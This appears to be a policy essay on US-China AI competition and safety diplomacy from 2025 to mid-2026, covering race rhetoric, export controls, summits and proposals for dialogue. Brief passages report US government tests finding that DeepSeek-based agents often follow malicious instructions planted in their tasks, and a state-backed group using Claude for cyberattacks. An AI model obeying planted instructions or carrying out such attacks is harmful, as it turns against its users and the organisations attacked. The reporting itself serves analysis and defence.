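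## The race rhetoric of 2025 and its critics

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could reason through problems step by step about as well as OpenAI's best public model. Anyone could download R1. The same day, Donald Trump returned to the presidency and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety.

Over the next year, American officials spoke less about democratic values and more about national dominance. AI companies kept talking about democratic values and often talked about national dominance too. Critics replied that China was not in the race Americans were describing, and that talk of a race was weakening American safety rules and international agreements.

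### DeepSeek and the chip controls

Americans drew conflicting lessons from DeepSeek's R1. According to Transformer, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's AI order, which Sacks thought had hamstrung American companies. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers with little computing power were learning to use it more efficiently. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted tighter export controls.

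In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei disputed the popular story that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. The $6 million covered training one model but not the company's research or its chips, which he thought had cost about $1 billion. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months old. He also denied that export controls had made DeepSeek inventive, arguing that its chip shortage had not been much worse than its American rivals'.

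Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, he argued, it and the United States would both have such AI, and China might take the lead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China could not get them, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary advantage into a "commanding and long-lasting lead". He described DeepSeek's engineers as smart and curious, but "beholden to an authoritarian government".

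The essay does not mention AI safety, but Amodei said in his interview with ChinaTalk that a lead would give American companies time for precautions. Someone in Beijing who read only the essay would have found a plan for lasting American superiority, though a footnote said China should share in the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

### The Paris summit

Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety", according to *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz. His four priorities were to make American AI the global standard, avoid excessive regulation, remove ideological bias from AI, and help workers.

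None of the four goals Vance set for American industry concerned democracy. But in the same speech he said that "authoritarian regimes" had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military purposes, and he promised to block such efforts "full stop", according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He also warned European governments against partnering with those regimes.

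China and about 60 other countries signed a declaration that AI should be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and "human rights-based", the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2025) reported. The signatories included most of Europe as well as China, a one-party state. Two democracies, the United States and Britain, did not sign, according to DW (2025). A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

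China gave up very little by signing the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which covers only civil uses of AI and leaves out the military uses that most worry both governments. Alongside the summit, Chinese experts took a more practical step by launching the China AI Safety and Development Association with their government's support. It was a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, and its founders proposed international work to prevent serious AI risks. China had no such body in 2024, which was one reason it was left out of the international network of safety institutes.

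Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". It wanted the next one to focus on keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI, and the economic disruption AI might cause. It asked governments to make companies disclose their safety plans and to help measure dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks. Anthropic evidently saw no conflict between a democratic lead and international work on safety, but it did not explain how authoritarian governments would take part in that work.

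### OpenAI's "democratic AI"

In March, companies sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and wanted American AI to prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI", as Abiri recounts. It used competition with China to argue for building data centres faster, for the government to buy more AI, and for the right to train models on copyrighted works. Without access to such data, it wrote, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI." Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's document, at least one in every policy proposal.

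How China is governed has little to do with whether a company should pay novelists for their books. OpenAI may have sincerely feared a Chinese lead. But if a company can cite the contest between political systems to justify everything it wants, officials cannot use that contest to decide which requests would protect democracy.

Other companies combined the language of democracy with that of the new administration. Google wrote in February that "democracies should lead" in AI, and quietly dropped a 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. Anthropic told the White House that it supported the effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance". It asked officials to remove barriers to deploying AI rapidly but to develop the ability to test any powerful model quickly.

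In May, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help foreign governments build data centres and adopt its products. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI" and give countries an alternative to authoritarian versions. Its first announced partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies where political parties are illegal. OpenAI could reply that "democratic" described the principles behind its products, such as letting people choose how they use AI and preventing governments from using it to amass control. Even so, a country could join the American programme without being a democracy, as Singapore had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley.

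### Two action plans in one week

On 23 July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. In the first line, it wrote that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The administration wrote that it was "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) in *Against racing to AGI*. It planned to remove regulations, speed up construction, and export American chips, models and software together. Sacks defined winning as a world that ran on American technology rather than China's.

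The language changed only partly after Biden. In his farewell address in January, he had also said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and his officials told Axios that they had planned every move to keep China from winning. Trump's officials still objected to political censorship in Chinese models and to Chinese influence on facial recognition standards. They also wanted more research on understanding and controlling AI systems. The clearest difference was in the stated goal, as Biden had presented American leadership as a defence of democracy, while the new plan treated dominance as an end in itself.

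Chip policy did not follow the tougher language. The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and reversed the decision in July. Rendall and colleagues see such loosening and the dismissal of most federal employees working on AI as signs that the United States was not racing consistently.

Events in 2025 offer a rough test of which obstacle matters most. That year the US government said less about democracy and relaxed some of its restrictions, but official US-China talks on AI safety did not resume. The test is weak because talk of dominance may offend Beijing as much as talk of democracy does, the two countries were in a trade war, and Vance had shown little interest in discussing safety with anyone. Washington also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, on its export blacklist.

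Three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang announced China's own plan for governing AI at a conference in Shanghai. China called for global technical standards and for AI that was safe, reliable, controllable and fair. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The warning repeated China's 2023 complaint about exclusive groups. It also appealed to countries that did not want to take sides in a contest for dominance between the United States and China, though an organization based in Shanghai would increase China's influence.

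One report from that conference suggests how American rhetoric may affect debate in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one of the meetings had said the opening of the American plan made things very hard for people in China advocating safety guardrails.

Critics of race rhetoric most fear this effect, in which an American document weakens the people in China whom Americans would want to cooperate with. But the account comes from one unnamed person, and an American who already doubted the race framing made it public. Chinese leaders still endorsed AI safety that week. The line that caused the difficulty was about dominance and did not mention democracy.

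### Anthropic's restriction and testimony

In an interview with ChinaTalk early in 2025, Amodei described how China could share the benefits of AI. American companies could sell Chinese customers access to their models to develop cancer drugs or improve energy production, but block questions about hydrogen bombs or nuclear submarines. He called this "a useful form of trade".

Anthropic, which already barred customers in China, extended the ban in September 2025 to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. Chhabra (2025) explained in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Chinese companies had been using subsidiaries abroad to access Anthropic's models, and that Chinese law could force these companies to share data with the armed forces and intelligence services. Anthropic also did not want to help Chinese AI products win customers worldwide, a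 concern more about market share than safety.

The restriction contributed to at least one resignation from the company. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that autumn, wrote that about 40% of his decision came from his strong disagreement with its "anti-China statements", referring to its description of China as an adversarial nation. He thought most of his colleagues would also disagree with the description, and said that most of his other reasons involved internal matters. One resignation is weak evidence about other Chinese researchers in the United States, and Yao moved to another American company.

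Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American delegation in Geneva in 2024, was by then Anthropic's head of national security. Presenting the company's case to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December, he said the contest was "between systems of government, not peoples", and that its outcome would decide whether AI promoted democracy or repression. But he also spoke of winning "the AI race" and extending "American dominance".

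Chhabra recommended tighter controls on chips, on the equipment to make them, and on remote access to American computers and models. He also proposed voluntary safety standards for "like-minded" countries, which would encourage companies to test their models before release and publish the results. He did not recommend talks with China in his written testimony. He warned against selling China chips as good as Nvidia's H200, but six days later Trump announced that he would allow such sales. Policymakers in Washington could agree with Anthropic that China was a rival and still not adopt the policy it wanted.

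### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned in 2018 about talk of an AI race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his May 2025 argument that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate AI started as fiction and in important ways was still fiction. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. In his view, the strong version of the story came almost entirely from the West, often from people who stood to gain investment or weaker regulation, and the actual race to AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, was mainly between American companies.

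Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that they had found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They reported that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Transformer adds that the government's main AI strategy did not mention AGI, and that officials had not gathered the country's scarce chips into one place, as a serious state effort would probably require. The Transformer article is not independent support, because Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the research behind it.

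Funding also differs. The Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic, since it can simply mean general-purpose AI.

There is evidence on the other side too. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In February 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the People's Daily that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. At a Politburo meeting that April, Xi Jinping urged officials to master advanced chips and to "face up to the gap" in core technologies. Chhabra treated this as proof that the party was mobilising to overtake the United States. At the same meeting, Xi warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges", which an advocate of cooperation could quote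 just as easily.

Chhabra and the critics disagree less than their language suggests. He described three contests, to build the most advanced models, to spread a country's technology abroad, and to use AI in the economy and armed forces. The critics accept that China is working hard on adoption and gains influence from its downloadable models. They dispute whether the Chinese government is also trying to reach AGI first. If it isn't, it would give up less by agreeing to limits on the most powerful systems, and a deal might be easier to reach than Americans assume.

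A government that doubts AGI is near has less reason to race towards it but also less reason to worry about losing control of it, a complication that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do not discuss. They report "a strong appetite for cooperation on risks" in China, but that appetite could be for talks about fraud or cyberattacks more than about superintelligence. Talks on fraud or cyberattacks would still be worth having.

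China's plans can also change. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries most that talk of a race will become self-fulfilling, if Chinese leaders conclude from American speeches that they have to race. Rendall and colleagues share this fear. But nobody has shown that a Chinese leader changed course in 2025 because of what Americans said, and the success of R1 was an equally good reason for Beijing to take the technology more seriously.

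### How talk of a race weakens rules

Abiri asks what the race argument does to regulation, and focuses less on whether the race is real. He accepts for the sake of argument that security comes first. He calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice," in which governments put off safety rules until they have won. He thinks this makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules would slow companies down significantly, and winning adds more to security than careless development takes away.

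Abiri argues that leads in AI do not last because knowledge spreads quickly as researchers change jobs, companies publish their models, and competitors copy what works. An article in Lawfare adds that racing ahead can therefore speed up a country's rivals, and that military AI has no finish line after which the winner could relax. Both arguments count against sacrificing safety for speed, but they are weaker against Amodei's version, in which the leader uses part of a short lead to work on safety.

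Abiri shows that American politicians and companies cited competition with China to oppose regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. In 2024, according to Transformer, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them.

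The national security argument did not always work. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Abiri's claim that the argument is "nearly irresistible" therefore goes too far, although the argument clearly has influence.

Abiri finds a milder version of the same pattern in China. In July 2023 Chinese regulators issued rules for AI services that left out an earlier proposal to license them in advance, and Reuters described the result as "far less onerous". The regulators kept their security assessments and political controls. Chinese officials, like American ones, can use the race argument, and they would not need to mention democracy to do so.

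Domestic rules matter for cooperation because a government cannot promise another country limits it has no power to impose on its own companies. Abiri also sees a more direct effect, because each power fears that binding rules would restrain it more than its rival. Washington therefore prefers voluntary agreements with allies, and Beijing opposes any framework that might contain its progress. The result is statements of principle such as the Bletchley Declaration, whose only binding commitment, by his account, was to meet again.

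It is easier to show that these agreements are weak than to show why. Abiri's other example is the G7's code of conduct, under which AI companies voluntarily report on their risks. China is not in the G7, so mistrust between democracies and authoritarian states cannot have divided the members. They may have feared falling behind China, as Abiri suggests. They may also have feared competition from each other's companies, or been unwilling to write binding rules for a technology that was changing every few months. Another possible reason is that first agreements on a new problem are often vague, even between allies.

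### Replies to the critics

Amodei told ChinaTalk that two powers with "very different systems of government" and a long history as adversaries would race by default. In his account, AI's military and economic value drives the race far more than speeches do. He was sceptical of cooperation but wanted to try. He thought an agreement might make things 10% safer and that governments should "absolutely seize that 10%". He said achieving more would require compelling evidence that AI threatened every country, and he advised people who wanted a pause to produce it.

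Amodei also said he understood that Chinese officials had shown little interest in safety when the Biden administration approached them. If so, softer American language would not have achieved much. But he was not at those meetings, and other accounts say the officials were interested in safety but also wanted to discuss chips.

Another reply is that Chinese companies are less careful about safety. Anthropic tested whether DeepSeek's model would provide information about biological weapons that people could not easily find online or in textbooks. Amodei said it did worse than almost any other model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not think it was dangerous yet, but thought later models might be. In September the US government published its own tests, which also found DeepSeek's safeguards easy to get round. Software agents built on the model were on average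 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

These results are good evidence that the worry about Chinese AI is more than a sales pitch. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and the government had promised to win a race, but the two tests had similar results, and other researchers can repeat them because the model is public. The results don't show that authoritarian rule causes weak safeguards or settle whether to compete or cooperate. A model that helps anyone who asks also endangers China, which is a reason to discuss common tests with Chinese developers. Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

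The government's report also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives. American officials have good reason to care about propaganda, but Chinese officials could accept a finding about malicious instructions more easily if it came without one about their political system.

Chhabra testified that in September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a hacking group backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Such attacks would damage trust even if Americans spoke politely about China. But because the attackers used an American model, the case is also an argument for better safeguards in the United States.

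### What 44 policy documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compare what the two countries ask of AI developers, using 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and a few legal scholars. They left out declarations written for international audiences, so the results reflect what each side tells people at home, where it has less reason to sound cooperative.

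The researchers read the documents in their original languages in spring 2024, picked out 430 relevant passages, and sorted them by the risk or type of policy they concerned. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject, and discussed any differences in their judgments until they reached consensus.

| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
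| Moderate | Failures in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model tests; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot projects |

Chinese and American documents overlap most on ordinary product safety and only moderately on the dangers that could justify an international agreement. Both countries' documents mention chemical and biological weapons, but a Chinese standards committee added the subject to a safety standard in 2024 and then removed it from a later draft. A Chinese government think tank tested models for information about hazardous chemicals as one type of illegal content, grouped with gambling and pornography, while American officials asked how much AI would add to what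 an attacker could already find online. The American documents also contained much more discussion of AI escaping human control than the Chinese documents did.

Ideas still spread between the two countries without any agreement between their governments. A white paper from the Chinese company Tencent, for example, referred to the safety tests that American companies were running. Most of these documents date from years when Biden was describing a contest between democracies and autocracies, so that language did not prevent the two countries from developing some similar rules. We can't tell whether the rules would have had more in common without it.

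The comparison has several weaknesses. The Chinese documents included 13 from companies, and the American ones only three. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order that Trump revoked before the study appeared. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that American policy on chips and technical standards changed less between the two administrations. They did not calculate how consistently different readers would have sorted the passages. Two governments can also write similar rules but enforce them differently.

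They recommend that officials discuss how to test for dangerous capabilities and keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. They also suggest separate talks on reliability and adversarial testing, held in technical standards bodies and limited to commercial products. Companies in both countries would have reason to support those talks, because common standards would make it easier to sell their products abroad.

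## The return of official talks, January to August 2026

At the start of 2026, the American and Chinese governments had not held official talks on AI safety for more than a year and a half. AI Safety in China reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the dialogue to resume at Davos in January, and that another Chinese expert, Fu Ying, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at a security conference in Munich in February. The Trump administration showed little interest until April, when an American company announced a model that alarmed both governments.

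### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found previously unknown flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic, the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025.

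Thieves can use the same model as a browser company to find software flaws. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt the financial system. The US Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch their weaknesses.

Chinese banks had no such help. Semafor noted that Project Glasswing included no Chinese institutions and that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Anthropic quoted a Chinese security analyst who compared China to a country still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

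By early May, the White House and the Chinese government were considering discussing AI during President Trump's visit to Beijing, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). China suggested a formal dialogue led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Finance Minister Liao Min, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*.

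Former officials thought Mythos had changed minds on both sides. In the newspaper report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, recalled that Chinese officials used to find American worries about extreme risks rather abstract and tended to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. He said their "level of urgency" had since gone up. Sullivan had advised Trump's team to continue the Geneva dialogue, but thought the team took a laissez-faire view of AI until Mythos appeared.

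Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in the same report that American policymakers gave formal talks with China almost no support because they believed AI was a winner-take-all race. Three days after the report appeared on 11 May, the two governments were discussing AI in Beijing, so race framing did not prevent talks once both sides were frightened enough.

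### What the presidents agreed in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI (*Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*). Neither government published an agenda, a list of delegates or a date.

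The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry, but does not mention AI. Bessent, however, called the AI talks one of the summit's three most important achievements and expected them to begin within four to eight weeks.

Trump sounded doubtful. He told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing, and that this "does not really work that way too much", though he also said he wanted some guardrails. He was giving the race as a reason not to expect much from cooperation, which is what critics of the framing fear, but he had just agreed to talk.

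Bessent thought Beijing was interested in talks because the United States was ahead in AI. Lawder reports that Bessent did not expect such discussions if China were ahead. Bessent added that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world".

This is weaker support for the entente than it may seem. The entente's advocates expect rivals to negotiate with a coalition that is ahead, but Chinese experts were asking for talks in January, before anyone outside Anthropic was discussing Mythos. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva meeting produced little. The larger change since 2024 was in what AI could do, and American officials were now frightened too.

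Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, doubted Chinese claims to have little interest in human-level AI. Chinese experts had told him, or said publicly, that they were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". *Fears of an AI breakthrough* describes a related American worry, that Beijing would use its weaker position to win concessions, as many in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. A country's lead in AI may therefore bring a rival into talks and also give that rival a reason to ask it to slow down.

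Lawder cites a Reuters report that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, although Bessent said he knew nothing about it. Beijing may have agreed to talk because of Mythos, because Washington was loosening chip controls, or because a presidential visit had to produce results.

Three American senators commented on the talks without mentioning democracy, and their views did not follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that he supported the talks, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected it to steal intellectual property.

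### Anthropic's "2028" paper

On 14 May, while the presidents were meeting, Anthropic published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. The paper presents the contest with China as one between democracies and an authoritarian party, and says that Anthropic has no quarrel with the Chinese people.

In the good scenario for 2028, Washington has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When American companies release a much more capable model, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set the rules. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap data centres to much of the world.

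Anthropic's case depends mainly on computing power. It cites an analysis predicting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese laboratories have still stayed close to American ones, which Anthropic attributes to talented researchers and two loopholes. The laboratories smuggle in American chips or rent them in foreign data centres, and export law does not prevent the renting. They also use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them.

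Anthropic therefore asks policymakers for three things:

- stricter controls on chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, with more money for enforcement;
- penalties for large-scale copying of American models, and legal help for companies trying to stop it;
- support for exporting American AI, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese systems.

All three would also help Anthropic against its competitors, though that does not make the analysis wrong. The company also worries that a close race would weaken safety. It adds that, as of 2025, none of the leading Chinese laboratories had published tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that these laboratories often release models that anyone can download and remove the safeguards from.

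The paper discusses safety talks with China in two short paragraphs. It predicts that the talks will go better if the United States has a large lead, because the lead would give Americans more influence. In the paper's good scenario, the lead gives the United States leverage to make China cooperate on AI governance and trade.

Anthropic offers no example of a lead having this effect on safety, and the summit fits its argument poorly. The company estimated that American models were then only "at least several months" ahead, well short of the lead it wanted, yet Beijing agreed to talks. Anthropic could answer that agreeing to talk is easy, and that China would accept real limits only from a much stronger United States. The 2026 race model by Roussel and colleagues suggests the opposite, because in it a state that is far behind has the most to gain from taking risks.

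There is no sign that Anthropic's paper discouraged Beijing. The Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue five days after the paper came out. But Chinese officials could ignore a company's words more easily than a president's.

### Amodei's coalition and its critics

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed binding rules at home and a coalition of democracies abroad. Under the rules, independent experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

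Coalition members would coordinate these safety rules so that companies faced compatible standards in every member country. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend each other against hostile uses of AI and help each other get its benefits sooner and cope with any surge in unemployment. Amodei thought the stakes justified this because a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

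The proposal is more open than the entente of 2024. Democracies would start the coalition, but other countries could join if they met its standards, and each would keep full authority over its own affairs. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," Amodei wrote. The most important condition for China is that members must reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The Communist Party would have to give up methods it uses to stay in power, though China would not have to hold elections. The party would probably see this as a loss of the authority that the proposal promises to preserve.

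Jordan Ryan (2026) replied on 13 June in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation. Ryan welcomes Amodei's domestic rules but argues that the coalition could not provide the two things that managing global risks requires. One is verification, because inspectors need to see the places where the dangers are, including in countries the coalition does not trust. The other is legitimacy, because governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

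Ryan thinks exclusion would especially harm democracies, because their claim to write rules for others rests on letting people take part in decisions, and designing a system to keep others out weakens that claim. He points out that Amodei's plan treats developing countries only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poor cyber defences and would suffer badly from an AI-assisted attack.

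Amodei writes that the coalition is meant to grow, which is a partial answer. Ryan replies that universal membership is only a distant hope in the plan and does not shape its design. A country that joins late must accept standards others have already agreed on.

Ryan does not answer Amodei's concern about repression. Amodei would exclude some governments because they might use AI to make their rule permanent, and a body that admitted everyone would give those governments a say over rules on surveillance. Ryan writes only about dangers that cross borders, such as engineered diseases and uncontrollable AI. Both men could be right if democracies coordinated against repression while a separate, wider body dealt with accidents and terrorism.

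Nuclear history gives each of them some support. Ryan notes that governments designed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections for rivals as well as friends. But China did not join the treaty until 1992, on terms that others had set, so late membership can work when a country comes to see the rules as useful.

Ryan also raises a difficulty for his own side. Governments spent a decade negotiating inspections for the ban on biological weapons, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that work on verifying AI should start early, and wants a UN process to begin it. He would eventually like a body with broad membership to have authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. That would require Washington and Beijing to accept outside control over their leading companies, which neither has offered. The American rejection in 2001 also shows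 that democracies can refuse inspections.

Allies soon learned that Washington could cut off their access to American AI too, which gave them another reason to doubt the coalition. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. According to Brookings, the US government restricted foreign access to both models three days later, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. The order applied to foreign nationals in general, including those from allied countries. Asia Society suggests that it may have pushed other countries to seek independence in AI and to consider downloadable Chinese models. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable 5.

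### Chinese objections to the race

Chinese scholars writing around the time of the summit mostly attacked the idea of an AI race and said little about democracy. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that the idea is misleading because researchers, supply chains and open software still connect the two countries. She also thinks it rewards speed over safety and makes each side see the other's precautions as hostile. Politicians who have described AI as a race then find it hard to cooperate without appearing to give up an advantage.

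Xiao gives no example of a safety measure that failed for this reason, though Trump's remark on Fox News is at least consistent with her last point. She asks the two countries to manage shared risks separately from their competition over capabilities, not to stop competing.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai saw the competition over AI as a security dilemma. According to AI Safety in China, she favoured exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but only if both sides shared theirs. China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. Her objection is to who writes the rules, so it would apply to Amodei's coalition even if he never mentioned democracy.

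She also warned against a closed club of technological powers and wanted developing countries to take part. Analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations were less concerned about that, arguing that only China and the United States had the resources to lead the world towards effective rules. These writers do not speak for the government, but they can show more freely than officials which kinds of talks Beijing might tolerate.

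### Whether the political system matters in negotiations

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang argues that American negotiators should not forget how China is governed. She starts from a survey of 47 countries in which 69% of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. She thinks censorship and fear explain part of the difference. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised a proposed national system of online identification, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

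Wang argues that courts, journalists, unions and campaigners all put pressure on American policy, while nobody outside the Chinese state can do the same to Beijing independently. American negotiators will therefore bring domestic disagreements to the talks, while the Chinese will have a more unified position. She adds that Beijing's idea of "AI safety" includes protecting the party's control over information, so the two sides could use the same words for different goals.

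This is a stronger argument for paying attention to political systems than a general claim that authoritarian governments cannot be trusted. It leads to practical advice, such as defining "safety" before promising to cooperate on it, because an agreement on "harmful content" might help Beijing censor people in a way that an agreement to stop terrorists from building weapons would not.

It is less clear which side the difference favours. A government without independent critics can make a promise quickly and keep it even if it is unpopular, but it can also break the promise with less risk that a newspaper will find out. Wang herself considers some cooperation necessary, and notes that Beijing responds on its own terms to certain public worries, such as job losses and emotionally manipulative chatbots.

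The Chinese side may also be less unified than she suggests. Asia Society describes agencies with overlapping powers over AI, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the economic planners and the security services. They can present one position to foreigners without having settled who would carry out an agreement.

### Designs for talks that leave ideology out

Between May and September, several analysts proposed ways for the two governments to cooperate without settling their political differences.

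| Proposal | What the two sides would do | What they would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Compare methods of testing models for extreme risks | Secret knowledge, such as biological data, and any exchange of chips for safety promises |
| Sheehan | Improve safety separately and tell each other about threats and good methods | Bargaining over export controls |
| Brookings | Hold regular meetings of government experts on a short list of technical risks | Negotiation of any kind, limits on downloadable models, and Chinese access to American models |
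| Asia Society | Combine expert exchanges with political oversight and a few narrow agreements | A single arms control treaty |
| Xiao | Name emergency contacts and set up a joint technical group | A sweeping agreement on every aspect of AI |

Sheehan calls his design "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make AI safer because that served its own interests, whatever the other did. Talks would help them do it better and give each some idea of what the other was doing. Without that knowledge, he argues, leaders will assume that their rival is ignoring safety to win.

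Sheehan does not expect the two sides to trust each other. If a Chinese official says that his government takes a danger seriously, Americans cannot just take his word for it. But they can ask how Chinese laboratories test for it, and a detailed answer would be hard to improvise. He thinks Americans could also learn from China, which has four years' experience of registering and testing models. Much of that system exists to control speech, and he would not copy those parts.

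Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, adopt Sheehan's idea and apply it strictly. They reject a suggestion from Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, that the talks aim for modest limits on both countries' AI. They also think it is too early for the "red lines" on cyberattacks and military escalation that the analyst Paul Triolo proposed. In their view, pressing China to stop releasing downloadable models would be a mistake because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies in the name of safety.

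These designs avoid the dispute over democracy, but they also leave out chips, the subject Beijing most wanted to raise in Geneva. The Americans who proposed them hope that information about shared dangers will be enough to keep China interested, which is more plausible after Mythos than it was in 2024. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his company's. Still, such exchanges could go on for years without either country accepting a limit, and Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough.

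Asia Society thinks even modest talks could fail because, in both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models are not the ones with the authority to make decisions. The American testing centre cannot block a model's release. In April the White House removed the centre's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for now.

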